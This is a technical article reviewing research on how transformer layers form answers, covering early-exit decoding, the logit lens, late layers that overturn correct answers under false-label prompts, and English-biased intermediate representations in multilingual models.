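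Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the idea more precise. Let L(h) be the loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction, if the final classifier were applied directly to the hidden state h. If a block adds a small update F(h), the loss becomes approximately

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a block's update lowers the loss if it points at least partly against the gradient, making their dot product negative. The final loss is roughly the loss at an early block plus the dot products of all later blocks, so training favours updates that move against the gradient. But training constrains only the sum of these dot products. A single block could still look up "Mars", even though this lowers the loss only once a later block has turned it into "red".

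Jastrzębski and colleagues found that in image networks, the updates of all blocks pointed against the gradient of the loss on average, most strongly in the later blocks. In some networks, the first few blocks changed the hidden state drastically, and removing them ruined the predictions. They concluded that early blocks tend to build new features and later blocks tend to refine them.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on a language model, Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but random vectors with that many dimensions would have a much smaller cosine similarity. Deleting any one layer except the first hardly affected the model's average loss.

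### How an early exit works

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, built an early-exit method called CALM. They used T5, an older Google model in which one network reads the input and another, here with eight layers, writes the output. They trained every output layer to predict the next token, so CALM's early layers were prepared for decoding, unlike those of an ordinary model. For each new token, CALM works as follows:

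1. It decodes the hidden state after a layer and computes a confidence score. The most effective score was the gap between the two highest probabilities. Schuster and colleagues also tried the similarity between successive hidden states and a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token would match the final one.
2. If the score reaches a threshold λ, CALM outputs the top token. Otherwise it runs the next layer. The threshold can fall as the text grows, because an early mistake affects more of the text than a late one.
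3. After an exit, it copies the hidden state into the skipped layers, so that later tokens can still attend to it.

The threshold comes from a calibration on sample prompts. The user chooses a tolerance δ for how much the early-exit text may differ from the full model's text on average, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 5%. Calibration starts with a strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it measures the average difference E on n prompts. As long as E is below δ, the probability of measuring a difference this small if the true average were above δ is at most

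p = exp(−2n(δ − E)²)

With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, a measured difference of 0.05 gives p = 0.7%, so the threshold can go lower. A difference of 0.07 gives p = 17%, so the calibration stops and keeps the previous threshold. Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter bound in practice. The guarantee covers only agreement with the full model's text and doesn't depend on why the early answers agree.

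With this tolerance, CALM used an average of 5.7 of the eight layers when summarising news articles and ran 1.4 times as fast. For translation it used 3.4 layers and ran twice as fast. Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle, which exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final one. For summaries, the oracle used 1.5 layers per token with almost the same quality.

The oracle needs the final token in advance. It exits at the first layer that matches that token, even if the match is lucky or the next layer would have moved to another word. Its result therefore doesn't show that the model's answer was nearly always settled by the second layer. CALM needs more layers partly because it can't identify which early answers will last.

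### What early exit saves now

Early exit saves much less computation in recent models that weren't trained for it. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave each model an oracle that exits at the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final layer's. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. The table shows the share of layers skipped on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

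| Model | Year | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2023 | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama4-Scout | 2025 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Even the best of these savings does not justify losing five points of accuracy. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training has left fewer redundant layers. Across checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers grew less similar to the output during training. Larger models scored better on Wei and colleagues' measure of suitability for early exit, and the paper notes that training a model for early exit can improve the results.

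These figures don't show that the answer is missing from the middle layers. Wei and colleagues could have missed it because they decoded with the model's own unembedding, as the logit lens does. They also compared the logits for the whole vocabulary, and these can differ even when the top token is the same.

Many newer methods use fewer layers only to draft tokens, which the full model then checks and may reject. *SpecBound* (2026) drafts with early exits and passes every output token through all layers. *ConfLayers* (2026) skips layers according to intermediate confidence scores and reports speeds up to 1.4 times those of ordinary generation. *SEED* (2026) instead skips the first layers and drafts from the last ones, using representations of the context that have already passed through the full model, and reports better drafts than early exit produces.

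### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that models commit to an answer at a particular layer. They tested four open models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, which ranged from common sense to graduate-level science. Each prompt ended with "The correct option is: (", so the next token should be a letter. They applied the logit lens after every layer and ranked only the letters A to D.

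For each question they tracked the letter that the model ranked first at the end. They averaged its rank over all questions to get r_ℓ for each layer ℓ. The hard decision layer is the one at which this average improves most, that is, at which

r_(ℓ−1) − r_ℓ

is largest. On CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday questions, they found:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank of final choice, before → at the layer | Accuracy before → after → at the end |
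|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 26% → 87% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 24% → 63% → 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 30% → 56% → 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 45% → 68% → 76% |

Each model's hard decision layer was the same on all four datasets, except that Llama's and Granite's came later on the most difficult dataset. In Qwen and Llama, the layer also stayed the same when the questions had three or five options and when numerals replaced the letters. Fine-tuning changed the layer in only one case.

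Every model has some layer at which the average rank improves most, so finding one in all four models means little. The evidence for commitment is how sharp the change is and how consistently it occurs at the same layer. The change is very sharp in Qwen, whose final choice ranked first for almost every question from layer 25 on. The evidence is much weaker for Llama, whose final choice still had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Since no letter can rank below fourth, a different letter must have ranked first for at least 32% of the questions. Llama's accuracy also rose by 14 to 17 points after that layer on three of the four datasets. Even Qwen's accuracy rose by 20 points after layer 25 when the options were labeled with Roman numerals.

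Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could cut up to 44% of Llama's layers and keep competitive accuracy, but they didn't skip, remove or patch any layers. By their own figures, accuracy on CommonsenseQA would fall by 17 points. The oracle of Wei and colleagues could skip almost no layers in the closely related Llama3-8B. One reason for the difference is that an answer letter can rank above the other three while many other tokens rank above all four.

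The choice could also come before the hard decision layer. A model might first represent the chosen option by its content or its place in the list and only later convert this into a label. The logit lens would then show a sudden decision at the layer that writes the label. This would also explain why the layer stays the same for letters and numerals. One could test this by taking the hidden state from a question with a different answer and patching it in a few layers before the hard decision layer. If the model then gave that question's answer, the state already contained the choice.

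### What the late layers add

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did intervene on layers. In their main experiments, which used Llama 3.1 70B and GSM8K problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Those updates changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones to the output probabilities, so the late layers seem to make important adjustments that depend little on one another.

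Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. This fits a result from CALM, whose oracle could copy hidden states from the first layers into the skipped ones with little loss of quality in the rest of the summary.

From about the middle of the model, the updates also tended to strengthen what the hidden state already contained, while many earlier layers partly erased it. The logit-lens readouts began to approach the final distribution at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model's second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token.

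Late layers matter to the output even though deleting a layer hardly affected Pythia's average loss, because a layer can change a few predictions greatly and still have little effect on the average. Csordás and colleagues looked for the largest effects across positions and prompts, since a layer might be needed only rarely.

Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that harder questions need more of a model's late layers, either across the difficulty levels of a mathematics dataset or across questions with more reasoning steps. Harder questions might need more of these layers if the layers weighed options. But the measure of depth counted only effects on later tokens, so it would miss any weighing that affected only the current token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found underused layers in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, including versions trained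 for reasoning, but calls for better-validated measures of depth.

### From readable to decided

If the top answer stays the same through the later layers, those layers may only increase its lead, or they may be able to correct it on other inputs. Suppose the hidden state after layer 20 contains scores for "yes" and "no" and a third number, which is 1 if the question contains a "not" and 0 otherwise. In model C, the later layers double both scores. In model D, they also add 4 to the score for "no" if the third number is 1.

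For a question without "not", the state might be (2, 1, 0). Both models then end with scores of 4 and 2, and the probability of "yes" rises from 73% to 88%. If the question contains a "not" and the state is (2, 1, 1), model C still gives "yes" 88%, but model D ends with scores of 4 and 6 and gives "no" 88%. Someone who tested only questions without "not" would see both models keep the same early answer. But even for those questions, model D's answer isn't settled at layer 20, because it still depends on the third number. Changing that number but not the two scores would reveal the difference between the models.

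Real networks correct early answers. Jastrzębski and colleagues studied images where changing a probability by less than ten percentage points would flip the prediction between right and wrong. In the last five blocks, the next block corrected a significant share of the wrong predictions. Late layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

An ablation can show whether the early answer contributes to the output. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes removing the direction of the answer token from hidden states at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one reasoning dataset, with the largest effect in late layers. For 7-billion-parameter models, the highest figures were 23% and 38%, depending on the model and dataset. But as with "Rome" in model A, removing support for a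 token can lower its score even if no later layer uses that support. The result is good evidence that the early support matters, but not that the answer was already settled.

A readable answer may also just be the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the upcoming word from the eventual answer in puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved by reasoning in writing. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. From the same hidden states, they used one small decoder to recover the candidate about to appear and another to recover the eventual answer. They recovered the upcoming candidate 97% of the time, against a baseline of 23%, but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, against 19%. The gap was similar at every layer they tested from layer 20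 of 32 on.

Han and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions, its final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate, so readable answers aren't always just upcoming words. But in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's multiple-choice prompts, the next token is the answer, so those experiments can't distinguish deciding on an answer from preparing to write its letter.

### One estimate or several alternatives

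Belrose and colleagues found that tuned-lens readouts tend to converge smoothly to the final distribution. We would expect this if the layers refined one estimate, and it gives no evidence of competing candidate words. The probabilities in a readout add up to 100%, so when one word's probability rises, the total for the others must fall, even if the model never compared them.

A readout can show two candidates when the hidden state contains only one estimate. Suppose a model estimates an animal's number of legs as a single number x, and the vocabulary contains only "6" and "8". The unembedding gives each number n the score 2nx − n², which is highest for the n closest to x. When x is 6.4, the readout gives "6" a probability of 92%. When a later layer raises x to 7.4, "8" leads with 83% and "6" falls to 17%. Only x has changed, although the readouts look like a contest between two answers.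 Because both scores depend on x, a researcher can't remove the support for "6" without changing the support for "8", as they could if the model represented the two answers separately.

In the multiple-choice experiments, the four letters often change places before the hard decision layer. These early rankings are probably mostly decoding artifacts, at least in Qwen, although the changes look more like deliberation. If the order were random, the final choice would have an average rank of 2.5, and just before layer 25 in Qwen its average was between 2.2 and 2.5 on the four datasets. The order therefore gave little information about the model's eventual choice, and its accuracy was also close to chance. In Mistral the averages were between 1.9 and 2.1, so the readouts already contained some information about the choice.

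The late layers could still weigh alternatives if some of their updates supported one answer and others supported another. This wouldn't require any layer to build on the previous one, so it would fit what Csordás and colleagues found. But they didn't measure which candidates each update supported or whether that support depended on clues in the prompt.

The early answer best fits the intermediate step among the four kinds of token, although unlike "spider" it is an unfinished version of the final answer. The ablations suggest that the final answer partly depends on it. None of these experiments shows a rival candidate with its own support in the hidden state.

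## Correct answers that later layers overturn

Sometimes a middle layer decodes to the correct answer, but the model outputs a wrong one. Researchers call this overthinking, which suggests the model knew the answer and then rejected it after more thought. The same word describes reasoning models that write many more steps than a problem needs, but that happens in the text, over hundreds or thousands of tokens, while overthinking between layers happens as the model computes a single output.

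### Internal classifiers in image networks

This sense of the term comes from image recognition. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached six small classifiers to each of four image networks, at the points where the network had done about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. In their main example they froze the network and trained only the added classifiers, which left the network's own answers unchanged. Unlike a logit lens, these classifiers are trained on the correct answers, so they may find an answer that the network's own last layer could not have decoded from the same state.

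Kaya and colleagues call overthinking wasteful if an internal classifier is already right and the remaining layers change nothing. On the easiest dataset, at least one internal classifier was right for 95% of the images. They call overthinking destructive if an internal classifier is right but the final answer is wrong. VGG-16, one of the four networks, correctly classified 59% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. For another 16%, at least one internal classifier was right but the final answer was wrong. Kaya and colleagues call the sum, 75%, the "cumulative accuracy".

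Reaching that accuracy in practice would require knowing which classifier to trust on each image. Some of the six will also be right by luck. The table compares the destructive effect with six random guesses. The shares of errors are estimates based on the four networks' average accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | Images with a lost right answer | Share of all errors | At least one of six random guesses right |
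|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4% | about 50% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 13% | about 43% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14% | about 33% | 3% |

Random guessing would produce almost the same rate on CIFAR-10 but a much lower one on the other two datasets, so the internal classifiers must have used information in those images. But a fairer comparison would use a separately trained network with the same accuracy as the internal classifiers. It would also get some images right that the original network gets wrong, and this wouldn't show that the original network had produced those answers and then lost them.

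Internal classifiers had an average confidence of about 0.3 in the correct answers that later layers overturned, compared with 0.6 in other correct predictions. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up confusing details. The first classifier identified one photograph correctly from the general shape of a banana, but the final layer relied on the exposed tip and predicted "ice cream".

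### Prompts with false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar pattern in language models. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, using prompts that listed up to 40 labelled examples and then asked for the label of a new input. In one version all the labels were right, and in the other every class was consistently mislabelled, so that positive film reviews might be labelled "Negative" and negative ones "Positive".

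With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the examples had false labels than when they had true ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the particular wrong label taught in the examples about twice as often as it did without examples, so the extra errors were not just random.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens after every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar under true and false labels. From what they call the critical layer onward, accuracy kept rising under true labels but fell under false ones. In GPT-J, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Under false labels, the readout after layer 16 was more accurate than the full model on all but one dataset. They used the same layer for every question, so this result doesn't come from choosing the best layer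 for each one.

They suspected the late attention heads, which can bring in information from the examples, and tested this by ablation. The table shows accuracy under false labels, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
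| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers altogether. The effect was smaller in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX no ablation made a difference larger than the standard error.

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which the model sorts objects into plants, sports and animals. They scored each head by where it attends when the model is about to label the new object:

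score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

A head that spreads its attention evenly over three equally common classes scores 1/3 − (2/3)/2 = 0. A high-scoring head attends mainly to the labels of similar objects. If the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the new object is "beet", it attends mainly to "sport".

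Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between true and false labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy under true labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect on accuracy under false labels. Halawi and colleagues also decoded the heads' outputs directly and found that, on the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five. They call these heads false induction heads, after the induction heads that copy earlier patterns in a text.

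More than half the gap remained after this ablation. Halawi and colleagues may have missed some of the components that cause the gap, or setting heads to zero may itself have done some damage to the model.

More recent models show the same pattern. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, reproduced it in Llama models and used early exit, usually a way to save computation, to protect against misleading context. Like CALM, their system exits when a layer's confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the system discards the context and uses the model's answer to the question alone.

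To set the threshold, Wynn and colleagues compare each answer the model gives with context to the one it gives without. The loss is 1 if only the answer without context is right, −1 if only the answer with context is right, and 0 otherwise. An earlier method counted improvements as 0. If context spoils 10 answers in 100 and repairs 15, the average loss is 0.10 under the earlier method and −0.05 under theirs. For most datasets, some thresholds kept nearly all the benefit of correct examples and still did better than the full model on false ones.

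In cases of overthinking, the early layers may give the right label because the examples have not yet affected the answer. The early answer would then be the one the model gives without examples, and the later layers would be adding the examples' influence, not revising a conclusion that already reflected them. One could test this by checking, for each question, whether the early answer matches the model's answer without examples.

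### A right answer at some layer

Other evidence for overthinking is much weaker than it looks. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAEE*, a method for choosing an exit layer for each input, report that when the full model was wrong, some middle layer gave the right answer in 90.66% of cases on average. This might suggest that the model nearly always had the right answer and lost it. But eight independent guesses at a four-way question include the right answer with a probability of

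1 − (3/4)^8 = 90%

The actual experiment made a lucky hit even easier. Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large, which has 24 layers, so 23 readouts precede the final one. Six of their eight tasks have only two labels. If each layer guessed independently among the labels, the chance of at least one right answer would be:

| Labels | Number of tasks | At least one of 23 guesses right |
|---|---|---|
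| 2 | 6 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 98.5% |

The reported figure is lower than all of these, probably because neighbouring layers tend to give the same answer and so amount to far fewer than 23 independent guesses. On a two-label task, four independent random guesses would include the correct label about 94% of the time.

When a task has only two labels, any layer whose answer differs from a wrong final answer must be correct. Suppose one middle layer decodes to "great" for every film review and another always decodes to "terrible". For every review, one of them is correct, though neither depends on the review. A useful baseline therefore has to preserve each layer's fixed biases and the similarity between layers, unlike random guessing.

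The simplest such baseline is how often some middle layer is wrong when the final answer is right. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 two-label questions correctly, and some middle layer disagrees with 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Then some middle layer has the right answer for 180 of the 200 questions the model gets wrong, and the wrong answer for 720 of the 800 it gets right. Switching to the other label whenever a middle layer disagreed would lower accuracy from 80% to 26%. Huang and colleagues report neither this rate nor a chance baseline for their 90.66%.

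Other work shows that late changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right are both common. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes models that take both images and text. When the two conflict, the models shift toward the text in late layers and end up wrong. But abrupt late shifts also occurred when the final answer was right, so always taking the answer from the middle layers would not fix the problem. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) studies late layers that correct errors in the middle ones. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), most wrong answers appeared in early layers and stayed the same to the end.

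RAEE chooses an exit layer without using the input's correct answer, so its accuracy is better evidence than the 90.66%. It looks up the 12 most similar examples in a labelled training set and exits at a layer that predicted their labels correctly. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, this raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. If 90.66% of the errors on this task had been recoverable, a perfect choice of layer would have raised it to 98.5%.

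The gain was much larger on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, where accuracy rose from 51% to 84%. Even this doesn't show that the middle layers had the answers. If one layer nearly always predicts "subjective" and another "objective", then choosing the layer that was right about similar sentences (the neighbours) just copies those sentences' labels. In one example from Huang and colleagues, all 12 neighbours of a positive review were positive. Predicting the label by a vote of the neighbours, without running the model, would show how much the layers contribute.

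### Letter counts that the model doesn't output

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave small open models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

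Yet a linear probe could recover the right count from the hidden state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time at most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, but they still recovered some of the information. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that components in the last layers suppress it.

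One study measured suppression by using the logit lens to track the probability of the model's final answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and its MLP widened it by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP added about 7.5 points and its attention heads added almost nothing.

The gap can widen even when the right answer becomes more likely. If the wrong answer "1" and the right answer "2" both start at 1% and rise to 45% and 35%, the gap grows from 0 to 10 percentage points, although "2" has become 35 times as likely. Datta and colleagues also computed the gap only for prompts that the model got wrong, where it must end above zero whatever happened in earlier layers.

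The push toward "1" in Qwen also seems to have little to do with the right count, since the same push produces a correct answer when the word contains the letter once. It looks more like a bias toward answering "1" than the rejection of a count. One patching result does support suppression. When Datta and colleagues copied the output of one late attention head from an intact prompt into a corrupted one, the intact prompt's right answer scored lower. But they didn't remove the late MLPs to see whether the right counts then appeared.

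A probe can recover a correct answer that the model may never have been using to produce its output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 74% of the trials where the model output a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. In those trials, the later layers hadn't erased the correct value, but the output didn't reflect it.

### Removing the false answer

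Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, intervened on the wrong answer. They tested Minerva-7B, a 32-layer Italian and English model, on 25 facts, using five Italian prompts per fact that presented the same falsehood in different ways. The model was wrong on 18 of the 25 prompts that took the falsehood for granted, as in "In which city is the Leaning Tower of Venice?" When the prompt asserted the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model was wrong on only one to four.

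For 25 of the 29 errors, the J-lens ranked the true name among the top ten tokens somewhere in layers 19 to 29. Davide and Collovà call these suppressed truths. A top-ten place is very unlikely by chance in a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, even over many layers and positions. But a question about the Leaning Tower might raise the ranks of several Italian cities. Davide and Collovà don't report how often an equally related wrong name reached the top ten, so the result lacks a matched baseline.

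They then removed one direction from the hidden states at every position in those layers and let the model answer again:

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Direction used by a truth probe | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the answers given after the false name or the random direction was removed, without knowing which had been removed. For the other directions, the number of corrections is an upper limit, based on either an automatic check or the few answers that changed. Removing the false name also made three answers worse.

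The controls show that the false name in particular helped sustain the error. The probe is a less useful comparison because it distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but only about 61% in the layers where Davide and Collovà removed its direction.

Removing a name's direction also tends to stop the model from writing that name, so the controls don't show that the model had suppressed the truth. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the true name's direction eliminated the name from 99 answers, often leaving the rest of the sentence intact. A model that can no longer write the false name "Venice" has to write something else, and the true name "Pisa" may be its next most likely answer. Removing the control directions doesn't block "Venice" in this way. A better control would forbid the false name only at the output and leave the hidden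 states unchanged. If that corrected as many answers, the false name need not have been suppressing the true one inside the model.

The ablation also removed the false name where it appears in the prompt, so from layer 19 on the model had less access to the falsehood, almost as if the question had been about "the Leaning Tower". It could have computed "Pisa" from scratch in the remaining layers. Removing the direction only at the last position would help rule this out.

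A correct word that later layers suppress is not necessarily a candidate answer. When the prompt asks how many people live in "London, capital of France", the answer is a number, so "Paris" and "London" are candidates for the city the question is about.

### Did the model change its mind?

A correct answer that later layers overturn has at least three possible explanations. The lens may have favoured the correct label by default. Separate mechanisms may have supported different answers, with the stronger one determining the output. Or the later layers may have evaluated the earlier answer and rejected it.

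Halawi and colleagues' results can't come from a lens that always prefers one label. For two-label tasks, they counted an answer as right only if the right label's probability was above its own median across the dataset, so a label that scores high on every input gains no advantage. Belrose and colleagues also found the pattern with a different lens, the tuned lens.

The early layers may still have relied on a simple association between the input and the label's meaning, such as linking a favourable review to the word "Positive". When Halawi and colleagues used "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative" as the labels for film reviews, early exit no longer beat guessing under false labels. The early layers apparently hadn't learned the labelling rule from the examples. Their early answer was a real response to the review, but not a considered answer to the task in the prompt.

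Separate mechanisms explain most of the other evidence. In the clearest case, Kaya and colleagues tested an image network that had been trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in a corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. We know that the training added a rule linking the square to "dog", even though the readouts look like a change of mind. In GPT-J, the heads that copy false labels have a similar effect. *Failure by Interference* (2025) likewise traces errors in closing parentheses to unreliable components that outweigh reliable ones when their contributions are added together.

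To show that the later layers assessed the earlier answer, researchers would have to show that what those layers add depends on it. Suppose the middle layers give the right label a lead of 3 points and the late heads add 5 points to the false label, which then wins by 2. An experimenter then patches in a state from a much clearer review, which raises the right label's lead to 6. If the heads still add 5 points to the false label, the right label wins by 1, and the model has only added up two sources of support. If the heads add much less because the review contradicts the examples, their contribution does depend on the earlier result.

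Halawi and colleagues' experiment meets part of the standard for deliberation. The false label gained support as the share of false examples grew, and the loss of accuracy rose from 12 points when half the labels were false to 28 when all were. Removing the copying heads restored some of the right answers, so the late layers probably still contained support for the right label. But nobody has varied the strength of the evidence for the right label in the same way, or measured whether the copying heads respond to it.

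## English words in the middle of non-English text

When Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, translates the French "fleur" into the Chinese 花, its middle layers decode to "flower", although the prompt contains no English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues found this pattern for many words and several languages. They quote an Estonian news site's popular explanation that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

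"Flower" and 花 are the same answer in two languages, so decoding both can't show that the model is deliberating between candidates. The English word could be an intermediate step that the model then translates, or an artifact of decoding a language-neutral state with a vocabulary that favours English.

### The three phases

Meta trained Llama-2 on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with an obvious next word that belongs to only one language. Translation prompts listed four word pairs and then a fifth word to translate. Repetition prompts asked for a copy of a word. Fill-in prompts asked for the word that fits a description, such as something found in gardens and often given as a gift. For Chinese, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read both probabilities directly from the logit lens. For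 German, French and Russian, they excluded words that start with the same token as their English counterparts. They avoided the tuned lens because it tends to show the eventual Chinese output.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | More probable version of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither |
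| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 16,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens, and an entropy of 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among two to four. The two smaller models went through the same phases. When the models translated from German, French or Russian, the word in the source language had a probability of zero throughout, so the middle layers were not just repeating the input.

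Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that the model translates into English and then out of it. They also measured how closely a hidden state h aligns with the rows u of the unembedding, relative to how closely the rows align with one another:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u) / average of cos²(u, u′)

Wendler and colleagues call E the token energy. It stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese overtook English. Much of the middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the next-token scores. They suggest that these layers represent concepts, along with context and the target language. They also suggest that the concepts lie closer to English tokens than to others because the model saw so much English in training. On this account, English is a pivot only in that it biases the concepts.

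### How a neutral state can decode as English

A word's score is the dot product of the hidden state with the word's row in the unembedding, so a longer row can win even if both rows point equally well toward the state. Suppose that a state has two coordinates, one for the concept of large size and one for language, which is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The row for "big" is (1.2, 0.9), and the row for 大, the Chinese word for "big", is (0.96, −0.72). Both rows form the same angle with the concept axis, but the English row has length 1.5 and the Chinese row has length 1.2. Without normalisation, the scores are:

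| Hidden state | Score for "big" | Score for 大 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 12 | 9.6 | "big", 92% |
| (10, −3) | 9.3 | 11.76 | 大, 92% |

The state in the top row doesn't specify a language, but it decodes as English. A later layer adds the instruction to write Chinese, which changes the readout to 大. The concept coordinate is 10 in both rows, and the model never represented an English word, even though the change in the readout looks like a translation.

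In Llama-2-70B, the rows have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so two rows could easily differ by 0.3. But Wendler and colleagues report these figures only for the whole vocabulary, so we don't know whether English rows are longer. They instead propose a difference in angle, in which English rows point more directly toward the concept. Neither explanation requires an English word in the hidden state. Scaling all rows to the same length and decoding again could separate the two explanations. If English still came first, length would not be the reason.

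A bias toward English can't be the whole explanation, though, because a lens that only favoured frequent English tokens would show "the" rather than "flower". The hidden state must contain something specific to flowers, so the disagreement is only about whether that content is in English.

The repetition task suggests that the available vocabulary affects the English phase. English came first in German, French and Russian even when the model only had to copy a word, but in Chinese the probabilities of the English and Chinese versions rose together. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. The English phase was weaker in languages where more words had their own token. Wendler and colleagues conclude that a lack of tokens forces the model through an English-biased space. The lens alone could also produce this result,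 because it can't decode a concept to a Russian word that has no row in the matrix. But missing rows can't explain the English phase in the Chinese translations, where both versions had a row.

### Moving concepts between languages

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses activation patching, which doesn't depend on decoding the middle layers, to test whether models separate concepts from languages. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, one prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last token from the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, one layer at a time.

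Up to layer 11, the patch changed nothing, and the model answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "limone", the Italian for lemon. After that, it answered "libro", the Italian for book. So the hidden state at the last token specified the output language before it specified the concept. In Wendler and colleagues' experiments, the English word became more probable only around the middle of the model, so the hidden state probably already specified Chinese when it decoded to "flower". If the model worked in English and chose the output language at the end, the concept would come first. But the order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual questions in which the concept did come first.

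They then asked whether the representation of a concept depends on the language of the input. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept and a language, averaging it over several languages gives

average state = concept + average of the languages

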